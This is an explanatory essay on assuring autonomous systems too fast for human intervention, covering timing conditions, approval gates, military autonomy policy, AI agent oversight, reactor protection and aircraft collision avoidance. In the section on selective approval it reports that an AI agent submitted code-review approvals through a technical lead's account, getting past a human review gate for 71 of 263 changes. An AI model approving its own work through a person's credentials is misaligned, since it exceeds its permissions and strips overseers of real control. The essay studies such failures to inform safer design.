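# Assuring autonomous systems that act faster than people can intervene

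## Why there may be no time to step in

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless cars, automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants, trading programs, some weapons, and AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send messages, move money or change files on someone's behalf. Assurance means building justified confidence that such a system is acceptably safe for its use. In aviation, much of that confidence has depended on a human backup. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues explained in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2018), a report for NASA, that the usual approach relies on handing authority from the automatic function to a pilot when something goes wrong. But some machines finish an action before even a skilled person could notice the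 mistake, decide what to do and stop it.

### The timing condition

Whether a person can help comes down to a sum. Counting from the moment of the error, intervention works only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} + t_{\text{rest}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Detection lasts until somebody realises that something is wrong, and it takes longer when the fault gives no visible sign or the person is looking elsewhere. Deciding takes longer when several explanations fit, or when the person needs someone else's permission. Acting includes the time to reach the control and, for a remote operator, the time the command takes to cross the network. The last term on the left is the time the system needs to come to rest once the command arrives. It depends more on physics than on people; a heavy vehicle on ice, for example, keeps sliding. Time to harm is shorter when the system is moving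 fast or margins are thin.

Sometimes a single step takes longer than the total time available. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) describes a hypothetical autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle ahead. It could alert its driver, who would have 10 seconds to react, but the car will hit the vehicle in 8 seconds.

Engineers have long had names for the time available before a fault causes harm. In chemical plants it is the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, measures it from a failure to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Car makers use a similar measure, the fault tolerant time interval, whose definition *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) quotes from the ISO 26262 standard. Both intervals start at the fault. A person has less time,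 because they cannot respond until the fault first shows and must act early enough for the system to come to rest before it causes harm. This shorter period is the intervention window, the time between the first moment an error could be noticed and the last moment its harm could be prevented.

A fault that doesn't look fast can still leave an operator too little time to respond. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) simulated faults in a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. It estimated the time available by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate of change. On one compressor the alarm sounded at 80 °C and the limit was 120 °C, so a rise of 2 °C a minute would have given the operator 20 minutes. Industry guidance asks for 20 to 30 minutes before a plant may count an operator's response to an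 alarm as a layer of safety, since the operator has to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The time available for the compressor fault was well short of that, as it was for a pressure fault and a liquid-level fault. The alarms could still be useful for these hazards, but the plant could not rely on an operator's response to them as its protection.

Just meeting the timing condition is not enough either. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, cites a rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the process safety time, and treats the fraction as a judgement about how cautious to be. Continuous control needs a faster response. Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, says the total delay from reading a detector, moving the data, computing and actuating should be below a tenth of the timescale of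 the process. Machines can fail the timing condition too. Tracking a crack that grows at one micrometre per second to within 100 nanometres leaves 10 milliseconds for all these steps, but moving one 100-megabyte image over a standard laboratory network takes about 80 milliseconds.

### A car at 30 metres per second

Take a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) that brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Braking postpones a collision as well as preventing it, so for vehicles it is simpler to compare distances than to add seconds. The stopping distance is the ground the car covers before the brakes bite plus the ground it covers while they work:

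$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

*Sight Distance*, from the Texas transport department's road design manual, gives the same formula in feet and miles per hour. At 30 metres per second, braking takes 30² ÷ 12 = 75 metres, whether a person or a machine applies the brakes. A person who needs 3 seconds to respond travels 90 metres before braking and stops in 165 metres, while a machine that needs 0.2 seconds travels 6 metres before braking and stops in 81.

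These numbers are rounded but realistic. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) puts the average reaction in recorded crashes and near-crashes at 1.3 seconds and average braking on faster roads at about 6.2 metres per second squared. The 3 seconds used here allows extra time for a person who is supervising the car rather than driving it. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports an end-to-end delay of 0.277 seconds for a driverless race car. *Engineering and Technical Concepts*, a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, lists fatigue, alcohol and age among the things that change a driver's response time. It also puts braking on ice at 0.15 g, which stretches the braking part of the example past 300 metres, so a quick reaction makes little difference.

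If an obstacle is 120 metres ahead, the machine stops with 39 metres to spare and the person does not stop in time, which is the argument for letting the machine drive. But if the machine is driving and fails to detect the obstacle, a supervisor can notice the failure after 0.2 seconds at the earliest, when a working machine would have started braking. The obstacle is then 114 metres away. The brakes must engage at least 75 metres from it, so the supervisor has only 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds, in which to intervene. A supervisor who needs 3 seconds starts braking 24 metres from the obstacle and hits it at almost 25 metres per second.

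An alert supervisor could ignore the machine, watch the road and brake on seeing a hazard. With an average reaction time of 1.3 seconds, the car would stop in 114 metres, which is just short enough. But a supervisor who does this every time is driving the car, and the automation serves no purpose. If the designers let the machine brake as late as it safely can, the supervisor has no time to step in, because a failed machine looks exactly like a working one until it is too late to brake.

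### Who can stop what, and until when

With a human in the loop, a person approves each action, as when a banking app holds a transfer until the customer taps "confirm". With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop the action, like a driver using cruise control. With a human out of the loop, nobody takes part while the action happens, as when a household circuit breaker trips before anyone smells smoke. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the person in the loop as a gate and the person on the loop as a switch. If the person does nothing, the gate keeps the machine from acting, while the switch leaves it running.

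One car can have all of these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, the car asks before changing lanes, lets the occupant overrule its route, and brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to correct. They still count a person who adjusts the braking thresholds beforehand as an "anticipatory" human on the loop. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which sorts AI incidents by the OECD's levels of autonomy, is stricter and classifies a fixed threshold that suspends accounts automatically as out of the loop, no matter who wrote it. The stricter usage seems better for questions of timing, because a threshold set in advance cannot respond to something its author did not foresee.

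The commit point is the last moment when anyone can stop an action from taking effect. For a letter, it is when the envelope drops into the postbox. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) point out in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after a payment or a delivered message "records consent too late".

Once an action passes the commit point, what matters is whether it is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its effects within a time and at a cost that those affected can bear. Deleting a family photograph is irreversible if it is the only copy, but not if another copy exists. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of reversibility for the tools that AI agents use. In its experiments with files, databases and web browsers, recovery depended on what the system had saved beforehand and what had changed since. The tools' own labels are a poor guide for now, as they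 disagreed with the paper's draft ratings for 118 of 481 tools. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risks, notes that stopping the source may not reverse effects that have already spread into other systems.

A safe state is a condition the system can enter and stay in without causing harm. A lift stopped at a floor with its doors open is in a safe state, but an airliner at cruising altitude cannot quickly reach one.

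Ambiguity at execution occurs when, just before an action takes effect, the instruction, the situation or the authority to act can be read in more than one way, and the readings call for different actions. For example, a removal crew told to clear the back room might find a neighbour's bicycle there, but they can phone to ask whether to take it. A machine with a one-second window has no time to ask, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it does when the right reading is unclear.

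### Speed, volume and absence

The remedy for a machine that people struggle to supervise depends on the cause, and people often blame speed when the cause is something else.

Speed in the strict sense means that each action is quick. It is the only obstacle in the case of the braking car, where even a rested, attentive and well-trained supervisor has only 1.3 seconds to step in. Hiring more supervisors would not help, because they would all have the same 1.3 seconds.

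A reviewer can run out of time because there are too many actions to check, even if each one alone would leave plenty of time. Suppose an agent takes a step every 5 seconds and a careful check takes 20 seconds. After an hour the agent has taken 720 steps, the reviewer has checked 180, and the backlog would take three hours to clear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users of AI agents are in roughly this position, and that repeated requests for permission produce "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Asking more often can therefore make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests and reads them all with one who reaches the three-hundredth routine request and clicks through a malicious one. Extra reviewers help with this problem, as do fewer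 and better-chosen questions. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) include among the failures to expect when agents work with other agents that oversight saturates faster than humans can intervene.

Absence means that nobody is watching, so even a single slow action goes undetected until someone comes back and looks. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) includes this in its risk assessment by recording how many hours a day an operator spends monitoring a system that shows no sign of malfunction or, failing that, the time between check-ups. An alarm that summons someone can solve this problem, but developers mostly describe logs, which cannot. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public papers and documents about AI agents and found monitoring records clearly visible in 37, the placement of checkpoints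 in 6 and means of recovery in 2. They chose the documents for their detail, and companies may have controls that they do not publish, so the count measures disclosure, not safety.

All of these can apply at once to an AI agent working overnight on hundreds of small tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that agents' failures can cause greater harm because humans have fewer chances to intervene.

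### Why anyone wants machines this fast

Slowing a machine down to give people time to intervene would, in many cases, cause the accidents it was meant to prevent. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested this by adding delay to driving software in a simulator. With up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, the software completed at least 91 per cent of its routes. At 150 milliseconds collisions rose sharply, and at 200 it completed between none and about 8 per cent of routes and crashed on at least 83 per cent. The exact thresholds are specific to those models in that simulator, but no approval step fits inside a fifth of a second, so insisting on one would itself be dangerous.

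Replacing the person with a machine doesn't guarantee speed either. *DrivingBench* (2026) had general-purpose AI models drive a real Toyota Corolla, which kept following its last command while the model worked out the next one. The median gap before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for the fastest model to 22.2 seconds for the slowest, so any of them would be a worse emergency supervisor than a person who takes 3 seconds to respond.

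Many fast actions don't need to be fast for safety. A car has to brake immediately, but most emails and payments could wait a minute without hurting anyone. It is therefore useful to ask what would be lost by delaying a given action. Much of the disagreement about assurance arises because people have different actions in mind.

### Four views, four questions

Some people think a person should approve every irreversible action before it takes effect. Others would let machines act alone when seconds matter, because they think waiting for a person does more harm than the machine's errors. A third group would have people set limits in advance and a fast automatic check enforce them. A fourth would have designers slow actions down and keep them reversible, so that people have time to catch mistakes.

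The disagreement is partly about whether people can intervene in time, and well enough to improve the outcome. It is also about what a machine should do when the instruction, the situation or the authority to act is unclear, and whether stopping is safe or causes harm itself. The case for letting a machine act alone depends on whether anyone can show beforehand that it is reliable, for instance with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

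## The case for requiring a person's approval before irreversible actions

A person who deletes the only copy of a patient's records, or fires on the wrong building, cannot undo the harm, but they can still answer for it by explaining themselves, paying compensation, losing their job or going to prison. A machine can do neither, so if it acts alone, the victims may find nobody to hold responsible. People who want human approval before every irreversible action therefore argue that a person, or an institution that people run, should decide before the action takes effect, and that the machine should not act if nobody decides.

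Accountability alone does not justify requiring approval at the moment of action, because a person can answer for a machine without approving each thing it does. A dog's owner answers for a bite that nobody authorised, and a commander could answer in the same way for an autonomous weapon. But approval at deployment covers only the errors that somebody foresaw, and approval at the moment of action has a chance of catching others. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives the example of security staff using an image-recognition system whose workings they cannot inspect, which flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who has to decide what happens next can watch the footage and see that there is no weapon. If the same system controls a weapon, the error leads to an attack. The people who deployed the system could not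 have ruled that error out, since they had no way of knowing which mistakes it would make.

Wood and Rebera also think people notice things that no rule mentions. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier who can legally be attacked, and still miss a reason not to fire. But they do not think that having a person in the loop guarantees control, and whether approvers decide well is a separate question.

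*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) defends human approval with an example in which it failed. In August 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position, and Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. The example is not evidence that people judge better than machines, and Ramos accepts that software comparing the sensor feeds might have changed the outcome. But within minutes Ramos had told the commander about the decision and taken responsibility for it. Ramos wants people to make lethal decisions in close ground combat, with machines informing them, but allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where conditions are less confusing.

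### Blocked unless permitted

Liu's *LERA* (January 2026) turned this view into a design. Liu argues that most systems with a human in the loop can still act when the human input is missing. Staff can skip an approval workflow when work is urgent, or fill in the record afterwards. An emergency stop helps only once the action has begun.

Suppose a program that manages a company's data works out that deleting an old customer database would save money. Under LERA the deletion would go through these steps:

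1. The program proposes the deletion. It may have found the cheapest and quickest method, but in Liu's terms that is optimisation, and it settles nothing about whether the deletion should happen.
2. A judgment layer considers whether the deletion may go ahead in these circumstances. It can draw on algorithms, written rules and human judgment. Its only output is a signal about permission, and it has no means of deleting anything itself.
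3. The signal goes to a gate that sits on every route between the program and the database. The gate accepts a signal only from the judgment layer, and checks that it is valid.
4. With a valid signal, the gate unlocks and the deletion runs. Without one, the command has no effect, however capable the program is and however often it repeats the request.

Liu compares the approval requirement to a circuit breaker, which lets no current through until somebody closes it. The approval gate must be physically or logically separate from the rest of the system, so that greater intelligence doesn't help a program get past it.

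Liu describes existing systems as "default-execute", meaning that they run unless stopped, and wants them to be "default-block", meaning that they are blocked unless permitted. Baum and Laux make the same distinction between a switch and a gate. Under LERA, the database therefore stays intact if the reviewer doesn't respond.

Requiring approval causes delay, which Liu accepts as "a deliberate architectural trade-off". When consequences are irreversible, safety and accountability come before speed, and making the process efficient can wait until someone has decided whether the action is legitimate.

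LERA is a conceptual paper. Liu built no prototype and did not measure how much delay such a gate would add or how many bad actions it would stop. Liu says responsibility for irreversible consequences currently rests with people and the institutions they govern, but treats the choice of who or what judges as a matter for governance. Since the judgment layer may use rules and algorithms, an institution could perhaps write a rule once and have the layer apply it in milliseconds from then on. That would be much more like approving limits in advance than having a person approve each action.

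Liu also does not specify how much a single permission covers. It could cover one deletion, a night's work or an entire class of weapon, just as a household breaker, once closed, can carry current for years. These permissions would give people very different amounts of control. Liu says explicitly that the architecture makes a person's judgment binding but does not make it correct, so a careless approval would allow an action just as a careful one would.

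### The military version

The best-known official rule about human judgment and autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. "Human judgment" means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it.

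The directive's firmer requirements apply to the weapon itself rather than to each decision to fire. Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It must complete an engagement within the time and area its operators intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Operators must be able to see its status and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields them. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for "urgent military need", though Congress must now be told of any waiver.

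In Liu's terms, this is a gate for a whole class of weapon. Once the officials have approved the weapon and a commander has decided to use it, it may choose individual targets itself. People are still accountable for the decision to use the weapon and for the result, but they may know nothing about a particular target when the weapon fires.

Beyond that, it is hard to say what "appropriate" requires. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls it "a flexible term" because what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Flexibility is reasonable, since a ship's defence against missiles and an infantry patrol need different rules. But the directive sets no minimum for how long operators must look or what information they must have, and it doesn't specify whether anyone must approve a particular target. A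 Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that an operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That is consistent with the directive only if someone who launches a weapon and takes no further part counts as being in the loop.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year afterwards, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The new version is supposed to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of the order. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to have been public by early December, so the January 2023 text still seems to be in force. Congress may not settle the meaning of the directive's wording either. NOTUS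 reported in June that the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but did not specify what that judgment would involve.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US policy group, argues that the vagueness makes compliance too easy, because an operator can satisfy the directive by approving a recommendation after a glance, and an attack with no individual approval might satisfy it too. Its essay *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (2026) describes a hypothetical intelligence officer on a destroyer who receives a recommendation to attack a small boat, with a confidence score of 94 per cent. She has time to read the score, but not to ask what the other 6 per cent contains or whether the radio signal came from that boat. She approves, and the system records her approval. In September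 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. It bases the figure partly on studies of drivers who resume control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, drivers cannot form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding keeps improving up to about seven. Longer delays can also be harmful. Research on identifying friend and foe in combat found that delays of around ten seconds in position updates did real damage. The reasoning is sensible but indirect, because watching a road is not much like judging a radar track. ARI also cites a Patriot missile crew that had less than ten seconds to decide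 and shot down a friendly Tornado jet during the Iraq war, but it concedes that the case doesn't prove five seconds would have prevented the error. A mandatory delay also doesn't ensure that the operator uses the time to assess the recommendation.

### Approval for some of an agent's steps

Developers of AI agents usually can't ask for approval of every step, because that would overload the reviewer, as in the previous section's example. It suits them better to require approval only for steps that destroy something, spend money or reach people outside the organisation. A coding agent might read files, run tests and rewrite its own draft without asking, but need approval before it deletes live data, pays an invoice or emails a customer.

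*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, July 2026) gives some idea of how often people design agents to require human approval. Macedo hand-classified the 50 loops in one public catalogue, the Loop Library. A loop is a set of reusable instructions that lets a coding agent work on a task, check the result and try again without a person prompting each step. Human approval appeared in 18 loops (36 per cent), mostly before destructive, financial or external steps or changes to live systems. Only one loop relied on a person as its main check that the work was right. The designers mostly used people to guard particular steps and left routine checking to tests and rules.

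The sample is neither large nor random, and another reader might have classified some loops differently. More importantly, Macedo does not say how many of the other 32 loops could take an irreversible step. The catalogue is a model of good practice if none could, but alarming if most could. The entries are also designs, so they show where an author intended a person to step in, and people may not have done so in practice.

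Larger surveys find far fewer written rules. *Loop Engineering* (2026) searched 36,487 GitHub repositories for signs of agent loops and confirmed rules for human approval or escalation in 13. But most of those repositories probably had no loop to control, since the search confirmed automatic triggers for loops in only 242. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites Madatha's survey of 10,008 repositories, in which fewer than 1 per cent of agents' configuration files declared any limits on permissions. Written limits look rare, but these counts don't show how often developers supervised agents live, because that leaves no trace in the files.

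A rule requiring approval may not ensure that a person gives it. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* also describes a twelve-week study at a financial technology start-up, which had begun to require that someone other than the author review each change before it joined the main code. For 71 of the 263 changes that followed, the only approval was one an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account. The gate checked that an approval came from the right account, and the agent could use that account. Liu's requirement that the gate accept signals only from the judgment layer would rule out such approvals, but Liu offers no method for verifying that a person is behind the signal. One method would be to require the technical lead to touch a security key.

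Choosing which steps to guard is difficult too, because steps that are harmless on their own can combine to cause harm. An agent might copy a confidential file to a shared folder, which anyone can undo, without noticing that another program publishes the folder's contents every night. *Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) describes a similar problem in an anonymised example of a cyberattack. People selected the targets and approved each escalation, while AI agents decided how to probe the defences and which weaknesses to exploit. The people saw summaries and had formal authority throughout, but did not understand what the system was doing at the time. Selective approval works only if somebody correctly identifies the commit point, which may come several steps before the one that looks dangerous.

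### When waiting does the harm

The main objection to this view is that waiting can also cause irreversible harm. A car that waits for approval to brake can crash, and a base that waits for permission to intercept a shell can be hit. Blocking actions by default treats inaction as the safe choice, even though there may be a point after which it is too late to prevent the harm.

A rough calculation separates the easy cases from the hard ones. Let $p$ be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, $q$ the chance that a reviewer catches the error, $H$ the harm if the wrong action goes ahead, and $W$ the expected harm from the wait. Leaving aside the reviewer's own time and mistaken refusals, approval does more good than harm when

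$$p \times q \times H > W$$

If one in every 200 payments of £100,000 is wrong, and a reviewer catches half the errors, approval saves an average of £250 per payment. An hour's delay will usually cost less than that. For the incoming shell, $W$ includes the lives of the people on the base, and few plausible values on the left would justify waiting.

Liu would not accept this calculation as the test, because it treats a judgment about whether to act as an optimisation problem. On this view, approval matters even when the reviewer catches very few mistakes, since somebody still has to answer for what happens. The view is hardest to defend when people on the base are about to be shelled, because it isn't obvious why they should accept a greater risk of being hit so that somebody can be accountable for the interceptor.

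Supporters of required approval reply that a system that cannot wait should not have the power to act irreversibly. Liu comes close to this in describing delay as "a necessary cost of preserving human sovereignty". The reply is strong wherever speed is only a convenience. A company loses little by making an agent wait until morning to wipe a database, and an attack planned days in advance can usually wait another minute while someone reviews the target.

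The case for requiring approval is weaker where people can't control how fast the danger arrives. Applied consistently to the braking car, the requirement would keep machines from driving at 30 metres per second, but people would still drive at that speed, and they make irreversible mistakes too. Even supporters of human judgment make exceptions for incoming fire. Directive 3000.09 waives the senior review for weapons that defend bases, vehicles and ships against time-critical attacks, provided that the weapons target objects and an operator supervises them. ARI exempts systems such as Trophy, which stops rockets and missiles fired at a tank within milliseconds, from its five-second rule because the time available is "a function of physics, not doctrine". In these cases people approve the type of weapon and decide when to switch it on, but they don't approve each shot.

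Such exceptions depend on the machine correctly identifying its target. A rule that lets it fire freely at objects does not protect an aircraft's crew if the machine mistakes the aircraft for a missile, and ARI's own Patriot example ended with the loss of a crewed aircraft.

The reply also holds only if one side can safely refuse the power alone. ARI concedes that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage against an opponent whose weapons fire at machine speed, which is one reason it would let commanders waive the rule. US officials have said that competitors might compel them to build fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, which would ease that pressure if rivals kept to it, but the US government does not support one. Fully autonomous weapons also appeal to armed forces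 because they could operate where an enemy has jammed communications. A weapon that needed approval could not get a request through there, however long it waited, so under Liu's default it would not fire.

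## The case for letting machines act alone when seconds matter

Waiting for a person's approval may do no harm when it keeps a weapon from firing, but it will do harm when a reactor is overheating. Protection engineers design the equipment that shuts down reactors and chemical plants, or pulls an aircraft out of a dive, when something goes wrong. They consider it a design fault to give a person a job that nobody could finish in the time available, because the safeguard then exists only on paper.

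Designers measure how quickly the danger arrives and how long a trained person takes to respond, and they give the job to a machine if the person would be too slow. People still choose what triggers the machine and what it does next, and they can be held accountable for those choices, but they make them months or years before the emergency.

### Reactor trip and the operator's minutes

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold rods of neutron-absorbing material above the core. Sensors measure quantities such as the neutron level and the coolant's pressure and flow, usually on several separate channels, and the protection system compares each reading with a fixed limit. When enough channels show that a quantity has crossed its limit (two out of four in many plants), the system trips the reactor by cutting the current to the magnets. The rods drop into the core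 under their own weight and stop the chain reaction within a few seconds. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but the design doesn't rely on them for fast faults.

Losing electrical power also releases the rods, so the reactor can run only while current flows to the magnets. This design is similar to Liu's gate, which blocks a risky activity unless it receives a valid signal. The trip system can stop the reactor without human approval but cannot start it.

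Just after a trip, the fuel still gives off heat at about 6 per cent of full power because the fission products keep decaying, so pumps must keep cooling it. People have time to do some of this work. After a pipe break, pumps inject water from a storage tank, and before the tank runs dry they must switch to water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building. A notice from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described a plant where some valves would move automatically for this switch, but operators would also have to complete more than ten manual steps, starting when an alarm showed that the tank was low.

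Designers need a rule for when they may count on people to do such things. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) sorted actions into those an operator could perform and those that needed automatic protection or a redesign. This standard, known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, relies on waiting periods. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, gave the periods from its 1994 edition, where $n$ is the number of separate manipulations that the action takes:

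| How often one reactor should expect the event | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| Less than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

An action with ten manipulations after a rare accident would need 35 minutes. The figures come from simulator measurements and are long enough to cover 95 per cent of responses, so most crews should be faster. According to GlobalSpec, which sells the standard, the periods are minimum values for the plant's design and not a basis for procedures or training. An operator who sees the problem after one minute should act then, but the designer can't assume this.

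On these figures, a designer couldn't count on a trained operator to make even one adjustment in less than seven minutes. ARI's proposed minimum for a decision to use lethal force is five seconds. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because ARI's is only a lower limit on the time for thought, while the nuclear one has to hold for nearly every crew. Still, protection engineers assume much less about what people can do under pressure.

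The waiting periods are partly a matter of convention. Lee and colleagues, who worked for a South Korean reactor design company, found that Korean safety analyses assumed operators would do nothing for the first 30 minutes of any event, including a break in the letdown line, which carries coolant out of the reactor system. For the American design the Korean plants were based on, the NRC let the analysis assume operators would act after 10 minutes. Lee and colleagues thought 30 minutes was too cautious and made the predicted consequences unnecessarily severe, but they wanted checks on Korean plants before anyone shortened it.

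In the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a chapter of the guidance that its staff use to review plants, the standard's method of breaking a task into steps is acceptable. But the chapter warns that its time intervals may not be accurate for newer control rooms, because the validation used analogue controls. (The society has since published a newer edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019).) A company that wants to count on an operator has to show that

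$$t_{\text{available}} - t_{\text{required}} \geq t_{\text{margin}}$$

The time available comes from an analysis of how the plant behaves during the event. The time required comes from a list of everything the crew must do, including acknowledging the alarm, finding the right procedure, talking to each other and walking to equipment. The margin covers uncertainty in both estimates. One acceptable margin is the longest time the crew would need to recover from any single plausible mistake.

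Suppose the storage tank will run dry in 40 minutes and the crew needs 12 minutes to switch the pumps over. If the worst single mistake takes 8 minutes to notice and correct, the crew needs 20 minutes in all and passes. The NRC would still review the plan more closely, because the difference between the 40 minutes available and the 12 required for the switch is 28 minutes, below its 30-minute threshold.

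The company then has to test its estimate. People who did not do the original analysis check it first, and later the plant's crews run the event in real time on a full simulator. Each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available, so one crew that is too slow fails the plan even if the average is good. If no manual plan passes, the company should consider automation under the guidance.

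The NRC's *Item B-17* gives an idea of how much automation might reduce failures. In 1982 the agency's staff assumed that automatic safety controls failed about once in 10,000 demands, while trained operators failed once in 100 under the stress of the first response and once in 1,000 later on. On those assumptions, automating an early action would cut failures a hundredfold, and automating a later one would cut them tenfold. But the rates were assumptions rather than measurements, and the staff thought that a more detailed analysis could change their cost-benefit score by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction.

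The NRC closed the issue in 2000 with no new requirements, for automation or anything else, after concluding that better training, plant-specific simulators and improved emergency procedures had dealt with the concern. The case for taking people out rests on how little time they have to act, so it is much weaker when they have plenty.

### Alarms in chemical plants

An alarm in a chemical plant doesn't protect anything until somebody closes a valve or stops a pump. The alarm sounds partway through the process safety time, so the operator's whole response and the plant's reaction to it must fit into the time that remains.

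Counting on an alarm that comes too late can seriously distort a safety calculation. Analysts estimate how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequency of the initial fault by the chance that each layer of protection fails. For an operator's response to an alarm, they commonly assume one failure in ten. If the fault happens once a decade and the alarm is the only protection, the estimate is

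$$0.1 \text{ faults a year} \times 0.1 = 0.01 \text{ accidents a year}$$

or one accident a century. But if the operator has two minutes for a ten-minute job, the response will nearly always fail, and the plant should expect an accident about once a decade. The company may also have decided, on the strength of the wrong figure, that it didn't need an automatic shutdown.

A plant can rely on both an operator and an automatic shutdown. The compressor that Akintoye and Harrow studied, for example, has an alarm at 80 °C and a limit of 120 °C. If the temperature climbed by 8 °C a minute, the operator would have five minutes between the alarm and the limit, too little time for the plant to rely on the operator alone. Engineers could add an automatic shutdown at 100 °C. If it took half a minute to work, the temperature would reach 104 °C, well below the limit. The operator would still have two and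 a half minutes after the alarm to find a gentler remedy than stopping the compressor, and if that failed, the shutdown would prevent the damage.

Setting the alarm at a lower temperature would give the operator more time, but an alarm set close to the normal working temperature goes off when nothing is wrong, and operators learn to ignore it.

### Pulling an F-16 out of a dive

Pilots sometimes fly working aircraft into the ground because they lose their sense of which way is up in cloud, concentrate too hard on a target, or black out when a tight turn drains the blood from their head. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's description of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, attributes 26 per cent of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. A blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, and recovery takes another 15, according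 to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The pilot can't respond to a warning while unconscious, and a jet descending at 200 metres per second would lose 2,400 metres in that time and another 3,000 before the pilot had recovered.

Auto GCAS runs in the background throughout the flight. It uses the aircraft's position and motion, a model of how the aircraft performs, and a digital map of the ground to predict whether a crash is imminent. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity.

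A simplified calculation shows how late it can leave this. For a dive at speed $v$ and angle $\gamma$ below the horizontal, a recovery uses up a height of roughly

$$h \approx v\,t_{\text{roll}}\sin\gamma + \frac{v^2(1-\cos\gamma)}{(n-1)g}$$

where $t_{\text{roll}}$ is the time needed to level the wings, $n$ is the strength of the pull in g and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first part is the height lost while the aircraft rolls, and the second is the height lost while its path curves upwards. At 200 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, with one second to roll and a 5 g pull, the aircraft needs about 141 + 299 = 440 metres. It is then about three seconds from the ground.

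The designers made the system wait because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a dive at 1,000 metres could be an attack or a blackout. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. If the aircraft is still diving by then, that is strong evidence that the pilot isn't going to pull up.

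In the braking car, waiting until the last moment left the supervisor no time to correct the machine. Auto GCAS avoids this problem because the pilot does the flying and the machine is the backup. If it fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it, provided pilots don't take more risks because they have it. But it can cause a crash by taking over when it shouldn't.

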